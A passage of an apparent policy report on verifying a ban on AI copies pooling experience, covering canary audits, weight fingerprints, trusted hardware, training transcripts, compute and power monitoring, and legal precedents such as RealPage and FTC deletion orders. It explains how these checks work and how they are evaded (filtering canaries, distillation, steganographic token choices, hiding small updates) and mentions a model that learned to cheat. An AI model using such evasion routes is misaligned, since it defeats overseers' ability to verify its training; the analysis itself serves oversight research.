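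The random draw protects the provider from being blamed for a model's default guesses. A model might tend to answer "Germany" for any supplier of machine parts, but that counts as a hit only if the auditor happened to draw Germany. The calculation also assumes that the canaries are independent, so 30 facts about one invented company would be a poor choice.

If the auditor repeated this audit for 1,000 pairs of unconnected tenants, she would still get about three false alarms. She can check each positive result by planting 30 new canaries. The chance of two false alarms in a row is about 1 in 90,000.

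A confirmed result would show that information had passed from tenant A to tenant B, but not whether it went through the weights, a shared memory store or a prompt. Timing might help identify the route. Hits within minutes of planting would suggest shared notes, while hits that start with a new release would suggest training. The auditor also has to rule out innocent leaks, such as an employee of tenant A mentioning a canary in a public forum.

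### Planting a skill

Planted facts may be a poor test of whose experience a system learned from if it learns by reinforcement. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the model practised on problems without becoming any more familiar with their written solutions. A supplier's address in a customer's files may likewise leave no trace in a model that is never rewarded for knowing it.

An invented tool would suit such a system better. Suppose tenant A's copies work with a fictional warehouse program that has several quirks. It accepts dates only in an odd order, rejects batches above a certain size and needs an unusual code to cancel a shipment. None of this is in the manual, so the copies have to learn the quirks by trial and error, and those that learn them complete more tasks. The auditor chose each quirk at random from 20 possibilities.

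She then gives tenant B's copies the same program and manual, and records only their first attempt at each operation, before they can learn from their own mistakes. If she uses 30 quirks, spread over several programs so that they are roughly independent, the calculation for invented facts applies again. A copy may try something outside the 20 possibilities, which makes a chance match less likely. Liu and colleagues' results for tool use make it plausible that this kind of practice leaves a trace, although they had access to the weights, which the auditor would not have.

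### Why general skills are harder to trace

The quirks of an invented program are still arbitrary facts, even though they are learned through practice, but most valuable skills are not arbitrary. If tenant B's copies start checking a patient's other medicines before suggesting a dose, they may have learned this from tenant A's sessions, from a textbook or from their own mistakes. The auditor can't list 20 equally good alternatives, because the skill is useful for being better than the alternatives.

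Membership is also harder to detect when a model learns general skills. Liu and colleagues trained models on two sets of mathematics problems. After training on one set, a 3-billion-weight model had a success rate of 77.9% on the problems it had practised and 45.9% on others, and the membership test was almost perfect. Practice on the other set helped more with new problems. The rates were 67.1% and 56.5%, and the test did considerably worse. When a lesson improves a model's work everywhere, an auditor has little difference to measure, yet such lessons are the ones a human bound most needs to restrict.

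A provider can also remove the traces and keep the lessons, sometimes for good reasons. Many privacy officers would welcome a simple filter that discards every name, number and procedure that appears in only one tenant's sessions. The filter would delete all 30 canaries but keep any method that copies had discovered at several companies. Aggregation has a similar effect because averaging dilutes rare lessons, and differential privacy deliberately strengthens this effect.

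Distillation can separate the lesson from the trace even more thoroughly. Suppose a model learns from tenant A's sessions, and the provider then has it answer 100,000 questions about logistics and trains a new model on the answers. The new model may learn how to plan a delivery route, but if none of the questions concerned the invented supplier, it has probably learned nothing about that supplier. Yin and colleagues detected distillation almost perfectly, but their auditor had the teacher's answers to test. Tenant A has only its own sessions, which the new model never saw.

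### What a negative result leaves open

An audit can also miss a transfer. If a third of the canaries reach tenant B's copies and the rest score at the chance rate, the auditor should expect 11 hits, and she has a 98% chance of getting at least six. If only a tenth get through, she should expect about four, and her chance of getting at least six falls to 26%. With 300 canaries, she would almost certainly detect a transfer of a tenth, because she should get about 44 hits instead of the 15 expected by chance. But planting more canaries doesn't help if a filter removes them all.

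Canary audits can therefore prove that pooling has happened, but not that it hasn't. They would work best against a provider that pools carelessly or has mixed up its customers' data by accident. If an audit gets no hits, an outside auditor can't tell whether the provider never pools or pools through a good filter.

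## What could inspectors inside a company verify?

Suppose a company declares that one of its models has learned nothing from deployment, and lets inspectors examine its weights, records and computers and question its staff. These inspectors have more evidence than outsiders, who have only the model's answers. To confirm the claim, the inspectors need to know which weights the company approved, whether customers' requests go to those weights, which training runs the company has carried out, what data went into each, and what copies have written to and read from memory stores. A company could already give good evidence about the weights it serves, but it is much harder to show that a list of training runs or data is complete.

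### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, so the string works as a fingerprint. The company can hash its weights when it approves them and send the fingerprint to a regulator, who learns nothing about the weights from it. An inspector can later hash the file on the company's servers and check that the fingerprints match.

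Fingerprinting the weights file is far more exact than change detection, and moving the model to new chips does not cause a false alarm. But harmless changes to the file also alter the fingerprint. If the company rounds the weights to save memory, it has to register the rounded version too and show that it came from the approved one.

If the regulator received the fingerprint before the model's first customer session, the fingerprinted weights can't contain anything from its customer sessions. They may still contain lessons from the deployment of earlier models, so the inspectors also need to know how the company trained this model.

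### Are those weights answering customers?

The approved file could sit on a disk while the servers run something else. One way to rule this out is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that such hardware can attest to a program, which means a remote party can verify which program is running by its hash. That program could check the fingerprint of the weights and sign every answer they produce.

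Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that developers have released a limited version of such certificates, and that the UK AI Security Institute has used similar hardware in a trial of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. They doubt that present chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's technologies in 2024. A regulator dealing with an ordinary company may need less protection than it would against a determined state.

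Inspectors can also re-run a sample of answers. In the simplest method in *DiFR* (2025), the provider answers at temperature zero, and the checker feeds the same text to the approved weights and confirms that each token in the answer is the one with the highest score. The checker needs the weights, so outsiders can't check a closed model this way, but inspectors on the premises can. The method is ready for use, and checking a random sample takes little compute. But machines round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to tolerate a few mismatches, and a very light update might go undetected. Baker and colleagues describe ways to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable, so that inspectors would no longer have to allow for mismatches.

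A cryptographic proof could replace the re-run, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time to generate one at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models like Llama 2. At 500 seconds per token, a proof for a 200-token answer would take about 28 hours.

Re-running answers can also expose shared notes. An inspector can reliably reproduce an answer with the approved weights only by giving them everything the copy read, including its system prompt and notes. If the company withholds a note from another copy that changed the answer, the re-run will probably not match the original.

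### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

A company could still keep some answers out of the sample. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device to prevent this. It would sit on every cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world, and work as follows:

1. The device rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry one too.
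2. It hashes the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes.
3. The company stores the contents.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the company has to produce the matching contents for checking in a secure facility.

Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals that the other side's components send, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

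This scheme is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme assumes that guards and physical barriers block every other way of getting data out of the cluster. Even then, the company could hide data in the model's answers by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

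The device would stop the company from secretly sending out the results of training, but it would not reveal training inside the cluster. This matters less for a ban on pooling than for a ban on secret training. If a company pools experience to serve its customers better, the improved answers have to leave the cluster, and inspectors can compare a sample of them with what the approved weights produce. But agents that do the company's own research inside the cluster may never send their work through the device, so they could pool what they learn without inspectors seeing it.

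### Training transcripts

When the company releases a new model, the inspectors need to know which data it was trained on. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed recording snapshots of the weights during large training runs and requiring the developer to explain each snapshot with a training transcript. A transcript contains the data in order, the training settings and a series of checkpoints. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked out how a verifier might check a transcript, a problem they called proof-of-training-data. Their method combined several tests.

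The developer first hashes all the data together and uses the result to generate the random starting weights and the order in which the data is used in training. If the developer later replaces even one record, the hash gives a different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards.

The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly produced it. For a record and a checkpoint, the measure is

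memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record

Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorisation of a record typically jumps at the first checkpoint after it trains on that record, then fades. Checkpoints that a developer simply makes up lack this pattern.

Finally, the verifier re-runs a few segments of training. She starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly because hardware varies slightly, so she has to allow some difference.

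The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting the re-runs.

### Why unlisted data is harder to find

The memorisation test can confirm that the developer used the listed data, but it can't find an unlisted record because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Re-running a segment of the training can detect an unlisted record, since extra data leads to different weights, but only if the verifier picks the segment in which the developer used it.

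Choi and colleagues tried adding unlisted computer code, equal to 5% of the data, to a single segment. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, so the verifier knew to re-run it, and the re-run exposed the addition. A developer could hide the unusual movement by also leaving out some of the listed data, but the memorisation test picks up even small omissions, so it would flag the segment for a re-run. If an addition is too small for either method to detect, the verifier can only choose segments at random. If she re-runs ten of 1,000 segments, she has a 65% chance of picking at least one with unlisted data when 100 segments contain it, and a 1% chance when only one does. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments. That amount would be enough for a company to add a few thousand instructive customer sessions.

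Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its data during training, so the developer can't fix the order of the data in advance. They describe an extension for data that arrives in large batches, each complete before training on it begins. Cursor's method of collecting customers' reactions and then updating Composer might fit this extension.

Newer work tries to record training as it happens. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* says full-scale training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is often impractical, and proposes a small trusted core that holds the model's state and applies the updates. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the core repeats a random sample of them. *PAL*M* (2026) uses hashes that a developer can extend as a dataset grows, and ties them to training on a mix of ordinary processors and GPUs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning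 for LLMs* (2025) works on zero-knowledge proofs, which would show, without revealing the data, that a developer fine-tuned a model on listed data under a stated policy.

A trusted core could solve much of the problem for a single model. If every change to the weights goes through the core, and the core records a hash of every batch, the list of batches is complete. But the hardware cannot determine where a record came from. A customer's session and an exercise written by an employee are both text, and the company could have another model paraphrase the sessions before training on them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also warns that TEEs alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used.

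Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the company to trace a random sample of its data to a legitimate source, such as a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated it. If the source is another model, the inspectors also need that model's training transcript, and perhaps those of the models that taught it.

### Is the list of training runs complete?

Inspectors could have a perfect transcript for one model and still miss a run that the company never mentioned. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. A sensible violator would try to evade whichever check is weaker.

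Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to look for undeclared work in a known data centre. Inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract what the declared work required. The estimate is rough because a chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical capacity, depending on the task and the software. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They say the study would cover a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but might not cover a rule about all of it. The claim that a model learned nothing from deployment concerns all of its training data, so it might fall outside the study's scope.

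In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how a country could show that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Inspectors might measure power use or network traffic to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Scher and Thiergart think a well-funded violator could defeat many such measurements, for example by accepting 20% slower training.

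They are more confident about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. The slow links are enough for inference on text but not for a large training run, which has to exchange huge lists of changes to the weights. Existing equipment could enforce these limits, whereas most of the other mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development.

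### An update too small to count

Both studies look for projects far larger than the update a company would need for pooling. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token, and the company trains it on a billion tokens from customers' sessions. At 10,000 tokens per session, that is 100,000 sessions. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the update requires

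6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The update is 0.006% of that. A full year of such updates, one every five hours, would come to about a tenth of the threshold. A model already above the threshold stays above it, but inspectors can't tell from the operation count whether its latest training data came from customers.

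A modern AI chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the update would take about 417 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an Nvidia H100, it would cost about $830. Running 2,000 chips for two months provides about 2.9 million chip-hours, nearly 7,000 times as many. Scher and Thiergart's slow links wouldn't prevent the update if the model fits in the memory of a single pod, because the pod's 128 chips could finish it in about three and a quarter hours.

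Power meters have a similar blind spot. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from their power use. Chips in these runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and a meter outside the company's control could pick up the resulting rise and fall in power. In the paper's simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

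The results are impressive for such a simple instrument, but all the power readings were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues were looking for one dominant training run. In their model, even a compliant data centre has four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together account for a tenth of the AI workload's peak power. A nightly update on customers' sessions would look like part of this background.

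### When serving is part of training

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference even less useful, because the model's attempts at its tasks are ordinary inference. If the attempts are customers' sessions, as they were at Cursor, the company would have done that computing anyway, and only the scoring and the update are extra. No measurement during a session can show whether the company will train on it next week.

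*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable as the two converge. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds count training but not inference, so they can't serve as a fallback.

Inspectors would therefore have to trace who copied the session records, where the copies went, and which programs opened them. Finding the records proves little, since companies also keep them for billing, security and repairs. An inspector would want to find a training program that reads the records, or a dataset whose contents match them.

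### Memory stores and private conversations

Copies can also learn from each other's notes without any training, so inspectors have to examine memory stores separately. They could begin without reading the notes, by running a program on a log of every write and read. For each note, the program can check whether the sessions that wrote and read it belonged to the same copy, under the rule's definition of a copy. Anthropic's memory service already keeps a record of changes, but many old versions disappear after 30 days, so inspectors who came every three months could find up to two months of changes missing.

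Inspectors can't tell from the log that an employee pasted a lesson from one customer's store into another's, or that a program condensed a thousand notes into one line of a system prompt. To find out, they have to compare the texts, which may include medical histories, legal advice and unreleased products. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Some AI companies also let customers choose to have nothing kept, which protects privacy well but leaves inspectors with no evidence.

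Baker and colleagues suggest several compromises. Companies could delete records after a few days if inspectors find no discrepancies, large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request, or inspectors could use hashes to choose a random sample for the company to keep. Storing data costs roughly 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model. Inspectors could also examine the records with programs on sealed computers that report only whether the company passed.

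These compromises work better for checking weights than for tracing notes. A random 1% of sessions is enough to show whether a company serves the wrong model. But if the company keeps only that 1%, then in only one case in 10,000 will it have both the session that wrote a note and the session that read it. Inspectors would probably notice constant sharing among thousands of agents but miss a valuable lesson that passed between copies once.

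### What staff know

Employees can often tell inspectors where a dataset came from, which can't be determined from hardware. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology and are already used by regulators in other fields. In one version, the company regularly sends relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the company can't tell who reported something. Staff can also check the company's declarations there and point out anything that contradicts what they know.

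Nobody can say how reliable this would be, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The published contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini, but a single $830 update might involve only two or three. A product that keeps learning from its customers is harder to conceal, because someone has to collect the feedback, design the rewards and notice when the model starts to cheat, as Cursor's engineers did. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may take over much of this work, which would leave fewer human witnesses.

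### Models that other people run

All of these checks require a company that controls the weights and admits inspectors. A developer that publishes its weights can still prove which version it released and perhaps what data it used. But it can't stop anyone who downloads the model from training it on their own agents' sessions, and the fingerprint of the original won't reveal that the modified version exists.

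Ansari reviews arguments that rules aimed at large cloud companies would not cover models that firms run on their own servers. A cloud company could check the models its customers run on its machines, but a firm with its own servers doesn't need a cloud company. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their study partly because checking it could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. A firm with a few hundred agents and one rack of chips could therefore pool its agents' experience every night, and inspectors would have no reason to visit unless somebody reported it.

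## What do existing rules on shared data and changing software show?

No regulator is known to have enforced a ban on AI copies learning from each other, but several restrict how companies use shared data or change software after selling it. The closest precedent concerns apartment rents.

### Software that learned from rival landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. Landlords gave it private records of applications, leases, renewals and vacancies, which it used to train its models and to advise competing landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued, alleging that RealPage was helping rivals align their rents. The parties proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). According to WSOC-TV, RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

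The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) separates model training from runtime operation. Model training is any analysis of data that creates or adjusts a model to make its predictions more accurate. Runtime operation is whatever the software does while it runs, such as recommending a rent. The main rules are as follows:

| Data | To recommend a rent | To train a model |
|---|---|---|
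| The landlord's own records | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public data, such as advertised rents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Other landlords' recent private records | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Other landlords' private records, at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, within limits |
| Facts about a rival's building that a landlord types in | Not forbidden for that landlord's own rents | Forbidden |

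Even when other landlords' rent records are old, RealPage may use them to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its models may not estimate the effect of location at any level finer than a state. The company had 180 days to retrain any model that broke these rules.

Under one exception, RealPage may use another owner's records for a building that has less than two years of its own, but only if the building's owner has no comparable building. The borrowed records must come from a different urban area, and RealPage has to stop using them once the building has two years of its own. A ban on pooling might need a similar exception, since a copy that starts a new job has no experience of it.

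The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the age limit. Twelve months is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases run longer. The rent on an expired lease is a poor guide to what a rival will charge this month, so the delay removes most of the harm. Skills stay useful much longer. If copies discovered last year how to get an awkward tax form accepted, the method probably still works, so a 12-month delay would do little to keep other copies within human range.

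RealPage pays for a monitor, whom the department selects and the court approves. For three years, or up to four and a half if the department extends the term, the monitor can read the code, obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models, and question staff. RealPage may not punish anyone for talking. The monitor therefore doesn't have to work out from recommended rents what data went into a model. RealPage's general counsel must also certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has complied.

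To prove a violation, the department only has to show that one more likely than not occurred. Under that standard, statistical evidence such as a canary audit could be important even if it left some doubt. The judgment expires after seven years, though the department can end it after four. The department can still sue over a violation for four years after the judgment ends.

It is too early to know how well any of this works, and outsiders may never find out, because the monitor's reports go to the government and will mostly stay confidential. In February 2026 the American Antitrust Institute asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the terms would stop RealPage from coordinating landlords through common pricing rules, and how much information about competitors landlords could still enter. The government replied that the settlement fully resolved the problem,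 as Perlman reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026).

Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords in private cases. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million. Fewer people would have a reason to help enforce a ban on pooling. The renters believed that shared data had cost them money, whereas a company that secretly pooled its copies' experience would usually be giving its customers a better product.

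### "Pooling or combining"

Some later settlements in the same case are stricter. Willow Bridge manages apartments for many owners and has its own pricing software. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, this software may not recommend rents by "pooling or combining" private data from buildings with different owners. Willow Bridge also may not train the software on rents, discounts or occupancy rates pooled across owners, however old the data is.

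The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes similar terms for Pinnacle, another large manager. Pinnacle may not use an outside company's pricing product that pools information across owners. If it chooses a product from a vendor other than RealPage, the vendor must certify that the product complies. Without that certification, Pinnacle must accept a monitor.

These settlements explicitly forbid pooling, both in training and in use. They can do this because their scope is narrow. A "revenue management product" is software that generates rents for apartments, and the Willow Bridge text expressly excludes general-purpose spreadsheets. The forbidden data are also easy to list. A general AI model, by contrast, does thousands of jobs, and nobody can say in advance which sessions will contain a useful lesson.

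The line also follows ownership, so it has the weakness of any rule based on reach. An owner with 50,000 apartments can combine the records of all of them. Competition law allows this because the harm it addresses comes from rivals losing their independence. For the same reason, it would offer no obvious grounds to stop a dentist's copies from learning from a shipping company's. Both kinds of sharing could exceed a human bound.

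Willow Bridge can also get around its stricter terms. It may use any product that meets the RealPage terms, so it could switch to software trained on other landlords' year-old records. A ban on pooling would face the same problem if it bound one developer and customers could buy from another.

### Rules for a finished product

RealPage's software does one job, and its maker decides when to retrain it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, considers what would happen if general models kept learning from their users. He argues that many AI rules are written for a finished product. Parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, a rough proxy for ability. That proxy becomes less reliable if models gain abilities while in use.

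Audits would go out of date too. Suppose auditors find that a new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. A pharmaceutical company then uses it for months, and the model learns the skills it lacked, though no one intended it to. If a rule required safety tests only at the point of sale, they would miss the change.

Liability would also be harder to assign. In one of his examples, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the harm unintentionally and probably lacks the expertise to notice it, while the developer has the expertise but has lost some control over the model. Learning through use also weakens rules that regulate companies' practices instead of their models, because important changes would happen after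 the developer had finished its work.

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, checks on individual users' versions, or limits on how developers let their models change. Monitoring each user's version could intrude on privacy. He calls his predictions speculative and says continual learning may never happen or may prove harmless. He thought no company had yet released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as a brain does, though he noted that Cursor was already updating Tab several times a day. Three months later, Cursor described doing the same with Composer.

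The argument is sound within its limits, but it fits poorly with a ban on pooling. Wilf-Townsend is mostly worried about solitary learning, which a ban would permit. Each user's model would change separately until there were at least as many models as users. When copies pool their experience through shared weights, they remain identical, so an auditor needs to test only one, and the developer keeps control of what they learn. A ban could therefore replace one changing model with 10,000 diverging ones. A regulator who worries mainly about dangerous abilities might reasonably prefer pooling.

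### Changes approved in advance

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have partly anticipated this difficulty by asking companies to describe future changes before they sell a product. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

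A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The provider can therefore keep the system on the market without repeating the assessment every time the weights change, as long as the changes stay within what it specified.

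The Act also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring system might reject everyone from a certain college and then learn from the records of successful employees. None of them went to that college, so the records seem to confirm the bias. The provider has to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. But the provider may still train the system on the decisions of a thousand employers, because the Act doesn't restrict whose experience a system learns from.

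These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Regulators have had almost no chance to enforce the duties on either timetable.

A coding model such as Composer would probably not count as high-risk, but the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as further development of the same model. A ban on pooling could borrow this definition, so that a developer could not avoid the ban by calling each five-hourly checkpoint a new model. The developer could still get around it by starting a new training run that included the old model's logs.

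The guidelines are more lenient toward other companies that modify a model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An update on 100,000 customer sessions takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one five-thousandth of the threshold.

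The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical software for more detail. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance on AI two years later. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
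- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. Once the agency has authorised both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided the new version finds at least as many strokes in test scans that the maker kept out of training.

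In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether an update will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients. This is close to the distinction between pooled and solitary learning, but the agency can authorise either. For a medical device, learning from more hospitals is usually an advantage.

A regulator could use most of this procedure to limit ability, including the fixed test set and the written protocol. But the FDA mainly wants to know that a device has not become worse, whereas a human bound would require proof that a model had not become too good. The maker of the stroke program wants it to do well on the test, because a poor result means delay and expense. A developer whose model had to score below a limit would benefit from a low score, so the regulator would have to make sure that the test measured the model's full ability.

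### Deleting what a company should not have learned

Regulators also need a remedy for models that have already learned from forbidden data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy rules, has ordered several companies to delete such models. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had used faces from their photos to develop the technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those users' data and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

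The FTC has since obtained similar orders. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face-recognition system, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from them. It also accepted a five-year ban on using such systems for security.

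The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data, so the FTC did not need to measure how much the photos had improved the technology. That measurement is the hardest part of a definition based on influence, and a ban on pooling could avoid it by using the same wording. But the FTC treated the data as forbidden because the company had misled the people it came from. That reason would not apply if users agreed to let a chatbot company train on their conversations.

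The severity of a deletion order also depends on when the forbidden data entered the model. If a company added customer sessions in last night's update, it can delete the new checkpoint and go back to yesterday's, losing only that update. If the sessions were in the data for the main training run, the company loses the whole model. Researchers are working on an alternative called machine unlearning, which, as *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* explains, aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch. It would be hard to apply to pooling, because a general skill may come from thousands of sessions and leave no particular passage to remove.

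A legislature would also need to state clearly that the company must delete any model it has distilled from the deleted one. A sworn statement like Everalbum's would be a weak check, because honest executives might not know which models were distilled from which.

### What a worker may take to a new job

People also carry experience from one employer to another, and courts have had to decide how much of it they may use. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A former employee may not take trade secrets to a competitor, but she may use the general skill and knowledge she gained in the job, even if her old employer paid for all her training.

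In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager who had run Faccenda's business selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans left, started a competing business in the same area, and hired several former colleagues. Faccenda objected that they were using what they knew about its customers, including the best routes, the usual orders and the prices. The English Court of Appeal ruled against the company. It distinguished trade secrets from information that an employee must keep confidential during the job but that becomes part of his own skill and knowledge. He may use the second kind after he leaves, unless a valid contract prevents it.

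To tell them apart, the court considered the nature of the job and of the information, and whether the employer had stressed that it was secret. It also asked whether an employee could easily separate the information from other information he was free to use. The sales information failed this test because the prices were mixed up with routes and orders that any driver would remember.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided a more technical case in *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960). Greenberg, a chemist, had developed cleaning products for his employer, largely by analysing and imitating competitors' products. The court allowed him to use the formulas in his next job because he had worked them out with his own skill and his employer had never confided them to him.

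Courts sometimes make people wait before joining a competitor. In 1995 a US appeals court upheld an order that kept William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, out of a new job at its rival Quaker for about five months. The judges thought he could not help using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans for the coming year. As with RealPage's records, a delay was useful because the information would become outdated. US courts have disagreed about this approach, and the federal trade-secret law of 2016 does not let them stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. An EU directive of the same year likewise protects employees' use of experience and skills acquired honestly in the normal course of their work.

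Applied to AI, this law would protect tenant A's supplier list and unpublished prices. Tenant B's copies could still use a better way of planning deliveries that the model had learned while working for tenant A, unless the method was itself a secret. A ban meant to preserve a human bound would need to do nearly the opposite, because a better way of planning, applied in every job, might help make a copy superhuman, while a supplier's address would contribute almost nothing.

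Still, the law lets employees take their skill to a new job partly for reasons that apply only to people. A worker can't leave her skill behind when she changes jobs, and she needs it to earn a living. An AI copy doesn't need to earn a living, and its provider can undo its learning by restoring an earlier checkpoint. Human skill also spreads slowly. Greenberg could take his to only one new employer at a time, and courts have never had to decide whether he could have given it to 10,000 chemists overnight. A legislature could therefore treat copies differently without contradicting the law on employees.

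A ban, however, could not rely on the distinction courts have drawn between specific information and general skills. Courts protect specific information that its owner can identify, so customers would have little basis for a trade-secret claim against a provider that filtered out their secrets and pooled only general skills.

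## Does demand for models that learn on the job make a ban unstable?

Neither customers nor existing law would do much to stop a provider from pooling general skills, so a ban would have to overcome the provider's own incentive to pool them. That incentive depends on how much pooling adds to what each copy can learn from its own work. Since the ban would still let copies learn individually, a company that broke it would gain only that added value, rather than the full value of learning on the job.

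### What pooling adds

The companies' own figures don't measure this difference. Harvey and Rakuten compared agents with memory to agents without it, and Cursor compared a new version of Composer to an older one.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that had no notes, agents that had notes from their own user's earlier tasks, and agents that could also read notes from other users' tasks. The study gave each of 20 simulated users an agent and tested the agents on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on recorded pages from real websites. At each step, an agent has to choose the right element on the page and the right action. In the main test, an agent's own notes never covered the website it was working on, but another user's notes did.

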